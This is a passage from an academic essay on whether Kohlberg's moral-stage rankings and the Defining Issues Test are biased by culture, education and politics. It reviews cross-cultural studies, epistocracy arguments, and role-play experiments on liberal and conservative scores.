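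It helped to give people a problem suited to their culture. In one Kenyan story, Daniel's brother pays for Daniel's schooling. Years later the brother has an accident and can't work, and Daniel's parents tell him to pay for his nephew's education. Daniel can't afford fees for both his nephew and his own son. Many people answered with a proverb, for example that if sparks land on you while you are holding a baby, you brush them off yourself first. For Taiwan, the researcher Benjamin Lee wrote a dilemma about whether a dutiful son should testify against a father who is spying for the communists.

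The scoring manual adapted less well than the stories. Snarey collected answers that earlier researchers had found hard to score. These answers were complete, but their stated reasons matched one stage while the view of society behind them belonged to the next stage up. Answers at stages 1 and 2 caused no such trouble anywhere. The errors would therefore tend to score sophisticated speakers too low, mostly outside the West.

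Snarey's clearest case comes from the kibbutz. Some members defended their choices by appealing to the community and the equal happiness of everyone in it. Scorers first guessed that these answers were stage 4, because they sounded like loyalty to a group. Snarey and his colleagues later decided that the speakers were judging society by a principle, which is full stage 5 reasoning. Snarey also cited village leaders in Papua New Guinea who blamed the whole community for Heinz's theft, since nobody had helped him when his wife was dying. Kohlberg's manual prepares scorers for a conflict between one man's duty and the law, but gives them little guidance on answers that assign the duty to everyone.

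Edwards thought these mistakes could be corrected. Kohlberg's team had built the manual from interviews, so researchers could extend it with interviews from elsewhere. She expected the biggest gaps to be in obligations that come with a role, such as a son's or an elder brother's. People in many non-Western societies may understand these obligations better than Americans do. Kohlberg admitted that his dilemmas had neglected ties to family, friends and groups.

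A better manual would be an improvement, but it wouldn't by itself remove construct bias, because someone still has to decide which unfamiliar arguments deserve a high score. The kibbutz members moved up because their reasoning turned out to fit the existing definition of stage 5. An equally thoughtful argument that didn't fit that definition would have kept its original score.

### Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park

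Shweder looked for such arguments in India. For *Culture and Moral Development* (1987), he, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared people in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, with people in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. They presented 39 short cases and asked whether the act in each was wrong, how serious it was, whether people could rightly change the rule, and whether the rule should hold elsewhere.

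The two groups agreed about some cases, such as breaking promises and incest between brother and sister, which both condemned. They disagreed sharply about others. In one case, a man has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Brahman children in Bhubaneswar considered this among the worst acts on the list, while people in Hyde Park saw nothing wrong with it. Most of the Indians also condemned a widow who eats fish, and most accepted that a husband may beat a wife who keeps going to the cinema without his permission.

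People in Hyde Park regarded many rules, such as those about food and dress, as conventions that a society could change, but people in Bhubaneswar rarely did. They saw the rules about widows and mourning as part of a moral order that a vote could not change. A Brahman who says that a widow's duty would bind her even if everyone stopped believing in it does not fit Kohlberg's middle level, which is meant for people who accept rules because their group or its laws uphold them. Shweder and his colleagues therefore proposed that there could be more than one postconventional morality, and that a rational person could hold one that was not based on individual rights.

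In later work Shweder and other colleagues sorted the reasons people had given into three kinds. An ethic of autonomy is about harm, rights and fairness to individuals. As Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Alternatives to Moral Development* explains the other two, an ethic of community concerns social roles, duty, hierarchy and interdependence, and an ethic of divinity concerns the sacred and the natural order. (Moral foundations theory, which psychologists use to compare liberals with conservatives, grew partly out of this scheme.)

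Kohlberg treats the three very unequally. A person can keep rising through his stages by reasoning better about individual rights, but someone who spends a lifetime refining her understanding of the sacred stays at stage 4 unless she turns to a different subject.

One remedy is to trace the development of each ethic separately. In a model of this kind described by Jensen and McKenzie, reasoning about autonomy appears early in childhood and people keep using it to much the same degree into adulthood, though the particular reasons they give are likely to change with age. A researcher can then ask how someone's thinking about community or divinity develops without treating it as a stage on the way to thinking about rights. However, this approach no longer provides a single score for comparing a devout villager with a secular lawyer.

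Defenders of a universal morality can reasonably reply that some of the disagreement in the Indian findings may be about facts. A widow who believes that eating fish would offend her dead husband's spirit has a reason to avoid it that an American could easily understand, since it concerns hurting someone. Maricopa Community Colleges also cite evidence that children in the United States, India, China, Turkey and Brazil all value fairness and think it wrong to harm others.

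But I doubt that this reply covers every case, and the beaten wife is the hardest one for both sides. People can see that she is hurt whatever they believe about spirits, so the dispute seems to be about a husband's authority. Anyone who respects the code of Bhubaneswar as a rational alternative also has to say what they think of the authority it gives husbands.

### Whether reason leads to liberalism

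In *Liberalism as Destiny* (1982), his review of Kohlberg's collected essays, Shweder disputed the claim that the highest stage is the best. He objected that Kohlberg presented the outlook of secular liberals as the conclusion anyone would reach by thinking hard enough. In his view, reason rules out some moral codes but allows several, including liberalism.

Nearly everyone accepts that we should treat like cases alike, but this rule doesn't specify which cases are alike. One person thinks that Heinz owes a dying stranger the same help he owes his wife, and another thinks that marriage makes the cases different. Both can apply the rule consistently. To choose between them, we need a further premise about how much marriage matters, which the rule doesn't supply.

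Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace one such premise to Kant. For him, moral action means following formal rules out of duty and has nothing to do with pursuing personal goals. Anyone who thinks ethics is largely about living a good life will reject that premise, whatever their culture.

Kohlberg's defenders can answer that some premises are better than others and that his stand up well to criticism. They may be right, but that is an argument in moral philosophy, and the evidence about the order of the stages doesn't support it.

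### Postconventional thought in ancient China

The best evidence that the highest stages aren't exclusively Western comes from old books. In *Kohlberg and Chinese Moral Philosophy*, Roetz (1996) applied Kohlberg's stages to Chinese thinkers of roughly the fifth to third centuries BC, when the old aristocratic order was breaking down and philosophers could no longer take the family, the state or the rules of propriety for granted. Roetz argues that the main schools of Chinese ethics began as responses to this crisis.

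Mo Di, the first great critic of the Confucians, rejected custom as a reason to keep lavish funerals. He said the same reasoning would justify infanticide and cannibalism, which were customary among some peoples. Confucius offered the Golden Rule as a single maxim to follow all one's life, and held that the duty of humaneness still applied among "barbarian" tribes. Mengzi and Xunzi, the other two great classical Confucians, defended the killing of tyrants.

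The most striking text Roetz cites is a chapter of the *Xunzi* that contains its own maturity ranking. Minor conduct is to serve one's parents and respect one's elders. Medium conduct is to be loyal to superiors and work hard for those below. Great conduct is to "follow justice and not the father", and to follow the Dao, the right way, rather than the ruler. Roetz matches these to Kohlberg's stage 3, stage 4 and postconventional level. The chapter also lists cases in which a good son should disobey, such as when obedience would endanger or disgrace his parents.

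This is strong evidence because the order is already in the Chinese text. Elsewhere Roetz has to interpret more. He finds stage 5 in Xunzi's view that the state is legitimate because it benefits everyone, although Xunzi never speaks of a social contract. Roetz also acknowledges that he doesn't strictly separate structure from content. A critic could reply that someone who looks for Kohlberg's categories in ancient philosophy is likely to find them.

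Other scholars had argued that Chinese morality is simply different. Alfred Bloom reported little "social principledness" in Hong Kong and proposed "social humanism", a concern for the particular people involved, as an equally high alternative. Roetz thinks the two are compatible, and illustrates this with an old story about a soldier who deserted three times because nobody else would look after his elderly father. The soldier might care only about his relatives, but he might instead reason that his comrades could manage without him, while his father had an equal right to live and no other protector. His care for one person would then rest on a principle.

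Roetz acknowledges limits to what he has shown. The Confucians never proposed democratic institutions or questioned the inequality of men and women, and their programme was chiefly for scholars. Philosophical texts also don't show how ordinary Chinese people reasoned, then or now. He grants that Kohlberg's theory puts traditions such as Daoist mysticism at a disadvantage, because they don't rely on argument.

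Roetz refutes the claim that only Westerners have reasoned past custom. The Confucians he describes also show that people can reason past custom and still defend a hierarchy, which makes it harder to equate postconventional reasoning with liberal politics. But finding this kind of reasoning in two traditions doesn't show that it is the best kind, and the Daoist might say that both have made the same mistake.

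### How to read a missing top stage

When researchers find no postconventional reasoning in a group, it needn't mean that the people there are incapable of it. Even when it is really absent, the reason may be that people who settle disputes face to face have less occasion to ask what laws strangers could accept. In an earlier paper on her Kenyan research, Edwards mentions a suggestion that the human species moved up Kohlberg's scale as its societies developed. That is uncomfortably close to Morgan's treatment of living tribes as relics of the past.

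The other possibility is that the scorers missed reasoning that was there. Shweder and Sullivan (1993), in *Cultural Psychology*, point out that groups can perform differently because test materials translate only partly from one culture to another. They add that failures of translation can reveal how people in a culture think, so researchers shouldn't discard them as noise.

Researchers should therefore examine the answers that scorers find difficult. If nearly all the adults in a village give answers that fit stage 3 or 4 comfortably, and people who know the language and customs agree with the scores, the top stage is probably absent from those interviews. If the most respected speakers keep giving answers that fall between two stages, as some kibbutz members did, the problem is more likely to be the scoring manual. Researchers can then ask local experts to explain the difficult answers,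 and have other scorers rescore them without knowing where they came from.

Using more than one kind of evidence also helps. People may argue from principle in a real quarrel over land or school fees but not when asked about the Heinz dilemma. Written traditions can show that a culture has the ideas even when a small sample of its members doesn't voice them. A researcher who has checked none of this should record the top stage as unmeasured in that group rather than absent.

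## Testing whether a ranking favours the educated

Village life and little schooling often go together, so the gap that Snarey found between villages and cities could be an effect of education. Education goes with higher scores inside the United States too. When Rest and colleagues revised the DIT, they also gave the original version to students at four levels of education. These are the results, with N2 scores from the revised test alongside:

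| Group | Average P score | Standard deviation of P | Average N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade (age 14 to 15) | 23.0 | 10.0 | 20.5 |
| New college students | 28.7 | 11.5 | 30.6 |
| Final-year college students | 33.7 | 14.1 | 40.4 |
| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 13.1 | 53.3 |

Older norms, which Rest and Narvaez published in 1994, cover higher levels of education. Graduate students in moral philosophy and political science averaged about 65, compared with about 40 for adults in general.

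Among the students in the table, level of education correlated with the P score at 0.62. Squared, that means education is associated with about 38 percent of the variance in scores. Rest and colleagues put the usual share at 30 to 50 percent in samples with a wide mix of schooling. Scores still vary a lot among people with the same education. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen final-year college student would outscore a randomly chosen graduate student about one time in seven.

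Theo Dawson reanalysed a large pool of Kohlberg's interviews and found that education strongly predicted moral stage there too. *Moral reasoning development* (Gungordu, Nabizadehchianeh and colleagues, 2024) compiles norms from 73,740 people who took the revised DIT between 2011 and 2020, and describes the rise with education as "general but not consistent". *Research on Moral Judgment Competency of College Students in Mainland China* (2017) reports no significant effect of education level among 811 students at one university in southern China, though everyone in that sample had already reached college.

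A gap this size doesn't by itself prove the charge of elitism. But the DIT's developers treated the gap as evidence that their test worked, and critics consider that reasoning circular.

### Using philosophers to check the test

In *Alchemy and Beyond*, Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) list what a good measure of moral judgement should do. The first requirement is to separate groups presumed to differ in expertise, such as junior high school pupils and doctoral students in moral philosophy. The DIT does this, and Salisbury University (2016), in a report on its own students' results, counts the high scores of experts among the evidence that the test is valid.

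Philosophers' high scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) are weak evidence that philosophers are morally mature, because the test's designers assumed this when they used those scores to check the test. Similarly, if a seminary checked its own test of moral maturity by confirming that bishops outscore schoolchildren, few outsiders would accept the result as evidence that bishops are morally mature.

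The presumption also affected how researchers score the test. Rest and colleagues kept the P score for two decades because it showed the expected trends more strongly than any rival index. They tried dozens of alternatives before settling on N2, which they compared with the P score on seven criteria. N2 did clearly better on three. It separated educational groups more sharply (an effect size of 1.29 against 0.85), showed bigger gains as people got older (0.99 against 0.76), and responded more to courses in ethics (0.31 against 0.23). The two were about level on moral comprehension, life experience and social behaviour, and N2 did slightly worse on civil-libertarian attitudes. N2's advantage was therefore largely that it tracked age, schooling and training more closely. Someone who suspects that the DIT measures education would expect this selection process to make it a better measure of education.

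Two of the other criteria also favour educated people. To measure moral comprehension, the researchers had people read a paragraph containing a moral argument and pick which of four sentences best summarised it, which is at least partly a reading test. One of their three indicators of "prosocial" behaviour was the prestige of a person's occupation, which correlated with the P score at 0.38. That indicator counts a corporate lawyer as more prosocial than a nursing assistant, a clear example of what critics call elitist.

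Checking a test against experts isn't circular if there is independent evidence of their expertise. A test of chess skill should put grandmasters on top, because their games show that they play well. The DIT needs similarly independent evidence, and Rest and colleagues have some. The P score correlated at 0.39 with a rating of how much community service people did, and in one review 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision-making were significantly linked to DIT scores. Those links could have failed to appear, so the case for the test isn't wholly circular.

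The case for ranking moral philosophers highest is weaker. Langbert (2010), in *Moral Maturity or Rigid Ideology?*, complains that the DIT's designers rank highly educated philosophers above fundamentalist ministers because the philosophers' thinking is more complex, and that they write as if the profession agreed on what moral maturity is. His post is a short polemic without data, but the second complaint is fair. Chess players agree on what counts as winning, whereas Kantians and Aristotelians disagree on what counts as good moral reasoning.

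### Whether the test measures verbal ability

People with high scores may simply be good with words. In 1995 the psychologists Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared gifted adolescents' DIT scores with their results on conventional ability tests and with their personality traits. DIT scores did not correlate significantly with the traits, particularly once the psychologists adjusted for verbal ability (in effect, comparing people with the same verbal ability). They concluded that the DIT "is simply another way of measuring verbal ability", and said that anyone who still uses it should also give an established verbal test.

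Rest and colleagues answered that nobody had claimed the DIT was related to personality. Rest had reported in 1979 that most of about 150 correlations between the DIT and personality measures were not significant, so he would have expected the new result. The DIT's supporters had claimed that it predicts other things, such as moral comprehension and political attitudes. After earlier researchers controlled for scores on an aptitude test, the DIT still had a correlation of 0.51 with moral comprehension, and of 0.36 with libertarian attitudes in a sample of 73 people. *Does Moral Judgment Development Reduce to Political Attitudes or Verbal Ability?* (1999), by Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry, gives the fuller reply. According to Rest and colleagues' summary, DIT scores predict all seven of the outcomes used to validate the test beyond what verbal ability and general intelligence can account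 for.

This is good evidence that the DIT doesn't simply measure verbal ability, since those correlations should otherwise have fallen to about zero. But it doesn't clear the DIT of the elitist charge, because schooling gives people more than a large vocabulary. Two people may have the same verbal ability when only one of them has studied political theory. She has often met the idea of a rule that everyone could accept, and will recognise it in a twelve-word fragment on a questionnaire, while the other may pass over it as vague. Controlling for verbal ability doesn't remove that difference.

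Adjusting DIT scores for verbal ability can also understate what the test measures. If working out a moral argument is partly a verbal skill, the adjustment removes some real moral reasoning too. Sanders and her colleagues were still right to ask for a verbal test alongside the DIT, because without one nobody can tell how much of a low score is due to reading ability.

### Flags, dogs and social class

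Some class differences in moral judgement appear even when people don't have to read a questionnaire. Haidt, Koller and Dias, in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), interviewed 360 people face to face in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthier south and Recife in the poorer north-east. They wanted to know whether people condemn acts that hurt nobody, a question Shweder's findings in Bhubaneswar had left open.

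The researchers wrote stories that were offensive but, as far as possible, harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. For each story, the interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether the act would be all right in another country where it was common.

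In every city they compared university students with adults of lower social class and about the same age. The students had roughly three years of higher education. The other adults averaged 11.5 years of schooling in Philadelphia and 7.8 in Porto Alegre, and in Recife none had gone past eighth grade. The table gives the average percentage of adults who condemned the five acts.

| City | Stop or punish: lower class | Stop or punish: students | Wrong in any country: lower class | Wrong in any country: students |
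|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife | 63 | 35 | 70 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre | 57 | 34 | 64 | 29 |
| Philadelphia | 63 | 19 | 63 | 14 |

On both questions, the students in Recife were closer to the students in Philadelphia than to the poorer adults in their own city. Students and poorer adults could differ widely. In Philadelphia, 80 percent of the lower-class adults would have stopped or punished a family that ate its dog, compared with 10 percent of the students.

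Differing beliefs about harm don't explain the class gap. Overall, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they thought someone was hurt. The gap also remained when Haidt and colleagues counted only the answers of people who found a story both harmless and offensive.

It is less clear that schooling explains the gap. The lower-class adults in Philadelphia were all Black and mostly Baptist, while the students were White and were Jewish, Protestant or Catholic. The researchers also recruited the groups differently, finding one outside a McDonald's and another among the maids and gardeners of the students' own households. Race can't explain the gap in Porto Alegre, where all the participants were White, but Haidt and colleagues warn that nobody could find two groups that differ only in class.

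The study didn't score anyone for maturity, but a ranking that treats harm and rights as all of mature morality would put the students ahead, and they were the unusual group. Psychologists who develop their scales on university students could easily mistake the students' outlook for the end point of development.

### Three explanations for the effect of schooling

If a ranking is strongly linked to schooling, education might develop people's moral judgement, or it might teach them a vocabulary that the scorers reward. The people who stay in education might also have already reasoned in the way the ranking favours when they arrived. The ranking is easiest to defend if the first explanation is true.

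Researchers can test for selection by following the same people through college. McNeel gave the DIT to 263 students when they entered college and again in their final year, and their average P score rose from 35.8 to 45.8. A review of a dozen such studies, covering 755 students, also found large gains. Differences between college students and other people can't explain these gains, because they occurred within the same individuals. But the students had also grown a few years older, and in a study that followed people for ten years after high school, those who never attended college gained too. A stricter test would compare applicants who barely got into college with those who barely missed.

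Selection probably still explains part of the 20-point jump between final-year and graduate students in the first table. The two groups were different people in different parts of the country, and professional schools choose whom to admit. The graduate group was also unusual. It had 37 dental students, who had already taken the DIT as part of their course, 13 students from a seminary, and only 3 doctoral students in moral philosophy, because the researchers couldn't recruit more.

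Telling better judgement from a better vocabulary is harder. In a review of more than 50 teaching experiments, classes that discussed moral dilemmas had an average gain of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for comparison groups. Students who spend a term discussing dilemmas may learn to think about them better, or may learn what a good answer sounds like, and either could produce that result. The DIT's lofty but meaningless items give some protection against this confusion, because people who have learned only how a good answer sounds should be drawn to them.

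Medical students are a useful case because they get a great deal of education, but little of it is about justice or rights. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* reports that students' moral reasoning, as measured by the DIT, declined during their training. *The failure of medical education to develop moral reasoning in medical students*, which also used the DIT, reports that it did not develop. These results count against the idea that the test simply measures years of schooling. They don't settle whether it measures judgement or vocabulary, since anatomy lectures teach neither.

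In the ten-year study, a researcher named Deemer interviewed the participants about their lives and rated how much stimulation they got from spouses, friends and institutions. That rating correlated with the P score at 0.66, compared with 0.52 for amount of schooling. If this result holds up, people can develop, as the P score measures it, without a degree. But the rater has to decide what counts as stimulation, and a university researcher may see more of it in a book group than in a large family that argues often.

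Researchers could get better evidence by rewriting the postconventional items in plain words, keeping the same principle, and seeing whether people with little schooling choose them more often. They could also look for differential item functioning by matching people on how well they understand moral arguments and checking whether those with less schooling still pass over particular items. If plainer wording greatly narrowed the gap between people with more and less schooling, much of that gap was due to vocabulary. If the gap remained, researchers could then check whether high scorers do better at something outside the questionnaire, such as settling a real dispute in a way that both parties think fair.

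### From better judgement to more votes

Even if the tests supported the ranking and education did improve people's moral judgement, giving the educated more power would need a separate argument.

In chapter 8 of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that nearly every adult, women included, should have a vote, but that wiser people should have more votes because their opinions on shared concerns deserve more weight. He rejected property as a measure of wisdom and proposed using occupation and education instead, so that a foreman might have more votes than a labourer, and a member of a learned profession or a university graduate more still. But he thought that even the poorest person should be able to earn extra votes by passing an examination, and that the educated should never have enough votes to outvote everyone else and pass laws for their own class.

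Mill's safeguards, a public test and a cap on power, are better than anything he required of the despot in *On Liberty*. But his use of occupation is open to the same complaint as the DIT's use of occupational prestige.

The American philosopher David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy" for rule by those who know more, accepts much of Mill's starting point. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he grants that political questions can have right answers and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that this gives them authority over others. He would ask such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If your neighbour knows more about nutrition than you, you have a reason to take her advice, but she has no right to decide what you eat. Estlund argues that power over other people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and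 that reasonable people will disagree about who the moral experts are.

Estlund adds that an educated group may share biases. Educated people in most countries are unrepresentative in class and race, and often in sex. They may have faults of judgement that go with those traits, and these may do more harm than their education does good. Estlund argues that adjusting the votes to match the make-up of the population may not solve the problem, because some of the biases may be unidentified and nobody would know how to adjust for them. Members of the group are badly placed to notice these biases, because everyone they consult shares them.

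In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan, the best-known recent defender of epistocracy, answers each point. On authority, he argues that citizens have a right not to live under decisions made by an ignorant electorate, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, even if they were selected fairly. His argument therefore doesn't require that knowledge give anyone the right to rule, only that the majority has no such right either when it decides incompetently.

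To address bias, Brennan suggests letting everyone vote while collecting each voter's demographic details and answers to a quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians would then estimate how the public would have voted if it had the same demographic make-up but knew the facts. Suppose an electorate has 80 workers and 20 professionals, and 20 of the workers and 15 of the professionals do well on the quiz. Among those who do well, 14 workers and 3 professionals support a policy. If only they could vote, the policy would lose by 17 votes to 18. Weighting each class by its share of the electorate gives the policy 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60 percent support, so it would pass.

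Brennan's scheme deals with the biases that come from leaving workers out, but not with those that people pick up along with their knowledge. If the 20 well-informed workers learned their facts at college and picked up a graduate's outlook there too, the statisticians will attribute that outlook to the other 60. This is the earlier problem of selection and vocabulary, but here it affects votes.

Even if Brennan is right, his argument gives little help to someone who wants to allocate authority by moral maturity. His quiz would ask factual questions, such as which party controls the legislature, so anyone who disputes the marking can look up the answer. Someone disputing a low P score has no such reference to check, and the people who wrote the answer key are mostly philosophers and psychologists with doctorates.

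## Testing whether a ranking favours the political left: correlations and role-play experiments

Liberals have often outscored conservatives on the DIT, and much of the support for the partisan charge comes from that gap. The gap may exist because the test's scoring penalises conservative views, or because people who reason better about justice tend to become liberals. To find out which, psychologists have asked people to take the test a second time while pretending to hold other political views.

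### How large the political gap is

In a study published in 1973, Fishkin, Keniston and MacKinnon compared the moral reasoning of 75 undergraduates on eight campuses with their politics. Students who reasoned at the high, postconventional stages rejected conservative views but didn't embrace radical ones. This is a narrower finding than that people on the left score higher.

Later researchers mostly used the DIT. Narvaez, Getz and colleagues (1999), in *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies*, report that Rest and colleagues reviewed 37 statistically significant associations between DIT scores and liberal political attitudes, usually correlations of 0.40 to 0.60. Correlations of that size mean that political attitudes are associated with 16 to 36 percent of the variance in scores, a little less than the share associated with education.

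A list of significant results leaves out the studies that found no significant link. In *Conceptualizing and measuring social and emotional learning*, Corcoran, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2019) combined 14 studies from 1999 to 2018, with 12,814 participants, and found an average correlation of only −0.07 between DIT scores and political orientation. If the 14 studies coded politics as the revised DIT does, with higher numbers meaning more conservative, then conservatives scored very slightly lower on average. The results also varied considerably between studies. Some of the research that Corcoran and colleagues cite found that liberals scored significantly higher, while some found no significant difference by politics.

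Some of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers measure politics. Irene Getz, a DIT researcher, wrote a questionnaire about civil liberties, with questions such as whether to ban books by people who have been involved in "un-American activities". Someone who puts rights and fair procedure first on the DIT will probably oppose the ban, so the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Other researchers ask people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. Bernardi, Bean and Massey (2004), in *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores*, did this with 115 business students and found that politics accounted for less than 1 percent of the variance in P scores.

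### Two readings of the same correlation

Rest, Thoma and colleagues, who designed the DIT, counted its correlation with civil-libertarian attitudes among the signs that the test works. According to Narvaez and colleagues, people who reason mainly about maintaining norms support authorities unquestioningly and back all established practices. As they develop, they start to hold authorities to account and support only the practices that serve ideals the community shares. After that change they usually find liberal positions more congenial, so the theory predicts a political gap in scores.

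Emler, Renwick and Malone argued in 1983 that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing". In their view, the difference between adults who put law and order first and those who put principles first is ideological. The law-and-order group may understand the principled arguments and still prefer their own.

Both accounts predict the correlation, so finding it again in another sample would not help to choose between them.

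### What the role-play test can tell us

In a role-play test, people answer the DIT once as themselves and once as someone of another political view would. The test relies on people usually being able to hide an ability but not fake one they lack. A fluent French speaker can pass for a beginner, for example, but not the reverse. Similarly, according to the theory behind the DIT, people can understand moral arguments at or below their own level but not those above it. If the P score measures a capacity, people should be able to lower it at will but not raise it.

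Suppose Paul, the invented respondent who scored 20, is a conservative, and a researcher asks him to answer as a radical would. If he originally ranked the law highly because he couldn't understand the postconventional items, he still won't be able to pick them out, and his score should stay near 20. If it rises to 45, he could apparently recognise those items all along but preferred other considerations.

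| Instruction | If the score measures a capacity | If the score reflects political choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a conservative would | Scores can fall | Scores fall |
| Answer as a radical would | Scores don't rise | Scores of moderates and conservatives rise |
| Pick the statements designed to be most advanced | The political gap remains | The political gap shrinks |

A rise in scores when people play a radical is much more informative about bias than a fall when they play a conservative, which is weak evidence because it is compatible with both accounts.

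### Asking people to look good

*DIT scores and political ideology* (Bean, Bernardi and Massey, 2001) describes an early experiment by McGeorge (1975) that did not involve politics. Three groups took the DIT twice. The control group took it under the ordinary instructions both times. The other two did so once, and the other time one was asked to "fake good" and the other to "fake bad". Faking bad lowered scores, but faking good did not significantly raise them.

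In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau got a similar result with Chinese junior high school students, who couldn't raise their scores by pretending to be someone with high principles of justice.

Hau took this as support for Kohlberg's view that the stages reflect what people can understand, and many users of the DIT have read McGeorge's result in the same way. But the inference from McGeorge's result is flawed. A conservative told to look as good as possible will probably answer as his own idea of a good person would, and that may be someone who respects the law. His score would then stay the same even if he understood every postconventional item. To raise it, he would need to know what the test's designers admire, which he can't learn from the instruction to "fake good".

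Hau's result is harder to explain away, because the instructions mentioned principles of justice. His participants were young, though, and may have been unable to understand the postconventional items. That would be evidence of a limit on understanding in early adolescence. We can infer less from it about university students, who supplied most of the evidence in the political dispute.

### Playing a radical

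Emler, Renwick and Malone recruited left-wing, moderate and right-wing students. Everyone took the DIT as themselves and then again as either a conservative or a radical. The left-wing students had higher P scores when answering as themselves, as in earlier studies. But when moderate and right-wing students answered as a radical would, their P scores went up. If the score measured only a capacity for moral reasoning, they shouldn't have been able to raise it this way.

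In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, Markoulis (1989) tried a version of the experiment in Greece, where the political divisions are different. His 75 participants were politically active students and graduates, so they presumably knew how their opponents argued. They completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one, and Markoulis read the results as support for Emler. He acknowledged, however, that telling moral arguments apart is not the same as understanding them, and that the instructions themselves may change how people complete the measure.

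The question then arose in accounting research, where researchers had used the DIT heavily and had generally found accountants and accounting students less advanced in moral judgement than the general population. If the test penalises conservatives, and accounting attracts them, some of that gap could be an artefact.

In *The Relationship Between Political Attitudes and Moral Judgment*, Fisher and Sweeney (1998) gave the DIT to 112 accounting students, who also placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. From the reported percentages, 52 were conservative, 31 moderate and 29 liberal. Two weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned the students to answer as an "extremely conservative" or "extremely liberal" person. Scores fell in the conservative role and rose in the liberal one. Sweeney and Fisher repeated the experiment with 137 accounting students in 1999 and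 got much the same result.

### Asking for the most advanced statements

In 2001 Fisher and Sweeney presented an experiment that avoids several problems with role-play, including the need to imagine being a radical. They randomly divided 221 accounting students from two universities in the American Midwest into two groups, and each student took the DIT only once. One group had the standard instructions. The other read that the DIT is a standardised measure of moral judgement, and that the researchers wanted to know whether students could identify the statements designed to represent its highest level.

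Liberals scored significantly higher than moderates and conservatives under the standard instructions. This gap disappeared under the new instructions (p = 0.92, meaning that if the groups were really equal, differences at least this large would turn up by chance 92 percent of the time). Conservatives given the new instructions scored significantly higher than those given the standard ones, while moderates scored about the same with either set.

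This is probably the best evidence in the dispute that conservatives' low scores partly reflect their preferences. Conservatives given the new instructions could evidently identify many of the statements that the designers rank highest. Those given the standard instructions were presumably just as able to do so, since the instructions were assigned at random, but they ranked those statements lower.

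Surprisingly, liberals scored lower when they looked for the most advanced statements than when they gave their own view, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Fisher and Sweeney concluded that the ordinary DIT overstates liberals' moral reasoning, because liberals choose some high-stage items that sound liberal without understanding the moral point. They may be right, but students looking for the loftiest statement may also lose points by choosing the test's meaningless items.

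Fisher and Sweeney (2002), in *Morality vs. ideology*, warned that accounting ethics researchers may have confounded political ideology with moral reasoning. If so, studies comparing accountants with other people on the DIT may have partly compared how conservative the two groups are.

### A replication that failed

Bean and colleagues repeated the role-play experiment with 98 students in accounting classes at three private institutions in the eastern United States. The table shows average P scores.

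| Students' own politics | Role they played | Number | As themselves | In the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Extreme liberal | 8 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Liberal | Extreme conservative | 8 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Moderate | Extreme liberal | 28 | 31.0 | 28.7 |
| Moderate | Extreme conservative | 20 | 25.5 | 26.9 |
| Conservative | Extreme liberal | 16 | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| Conservative | Extreme conservative | 18 | 27.6 | 26.5 |

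None of the changes in score was significant. Moderates who played a liberal scored slightly lower than before, and conservatives who played one gained less than a point. Before any role-play, liberals had scored a little lower than conservatives, so this sample had no liberal advantage to explain.

The groups were too small for the null result to be strong evidence. If the conservatives' two sets of scores correlated at 0.5, the 16 who played a liberal would have needed an average gain of about 8 points for the change to be significant, given how widely their scores varied. That is more than the 5-point gap between new and final-year college students in the DIT data described earlier. Bean and colleagues note that the liberals' 5-point gain would have been significant with at least 40 students.

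Another problem with the moderates' result is that those who later played a liberal had started 5.5 points above those who later played a conservative, even though the researchers say they took P scores into account when assigning roles. People who score unusually high once tend to score closer to average the next time, which could have hidden a gain.

Bean and colleagues also thought something was wrong with Fisher and Sweeney's 1998 data. The reported averages were 20.49 for stage 5 and 38.16 for the P score, which combines stages 5 and 6. They subtracted the stage 5 average from the P score average and got 17.67 for stage 6, more than twice the 8.16 in Rest's standard sample of college graduates.

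This criticism seems to confuse points with percentages. The six-story test has a total of 60 points, and 20.49 out of 60 is 34.15 percent. Subtracting that from a P score of 38.16 percent leaves 4.01 percent for stage 6, which isn't suspicious. The same three researchers give these percentages in their 2004 paper, where they no longer make the criticism.

In that paper, Bernardi and colleagues focus on the political scale instead. Fisher and Sweeney had counted points 1 to 3 as liberal, 5 to 7 as conservative and only point 4 as moderate. Bernardi and colleagues preferred a nine-point scale with three points for each group. When they gave both scales to 569 students, 31 percent changed category, and the number of moderates rose from 207 to 366.

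The choice of scale clearly affects who counts as a conservative, but it doesn't seem to explain why the replication failed. When Bernardi and colleagues regrouped their own role-play data as Fisher and Sweeney had, counting only the midpoint as moderate, they still found no significant effect. If that grouping had produced the earlier result, it should have had some chance of producing it here too.

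The averages for nearly every group in the 2004 paper match the 2001 averages to the second decimal place, even though the 2004 paper covers 115 students instead of 98. The sample was larger because the researchers started with six more students and excluded 17 for careless or inconsistent answers instead of 28. Adding students to a group almost always changes its average, so one set of figures is probably wrong.

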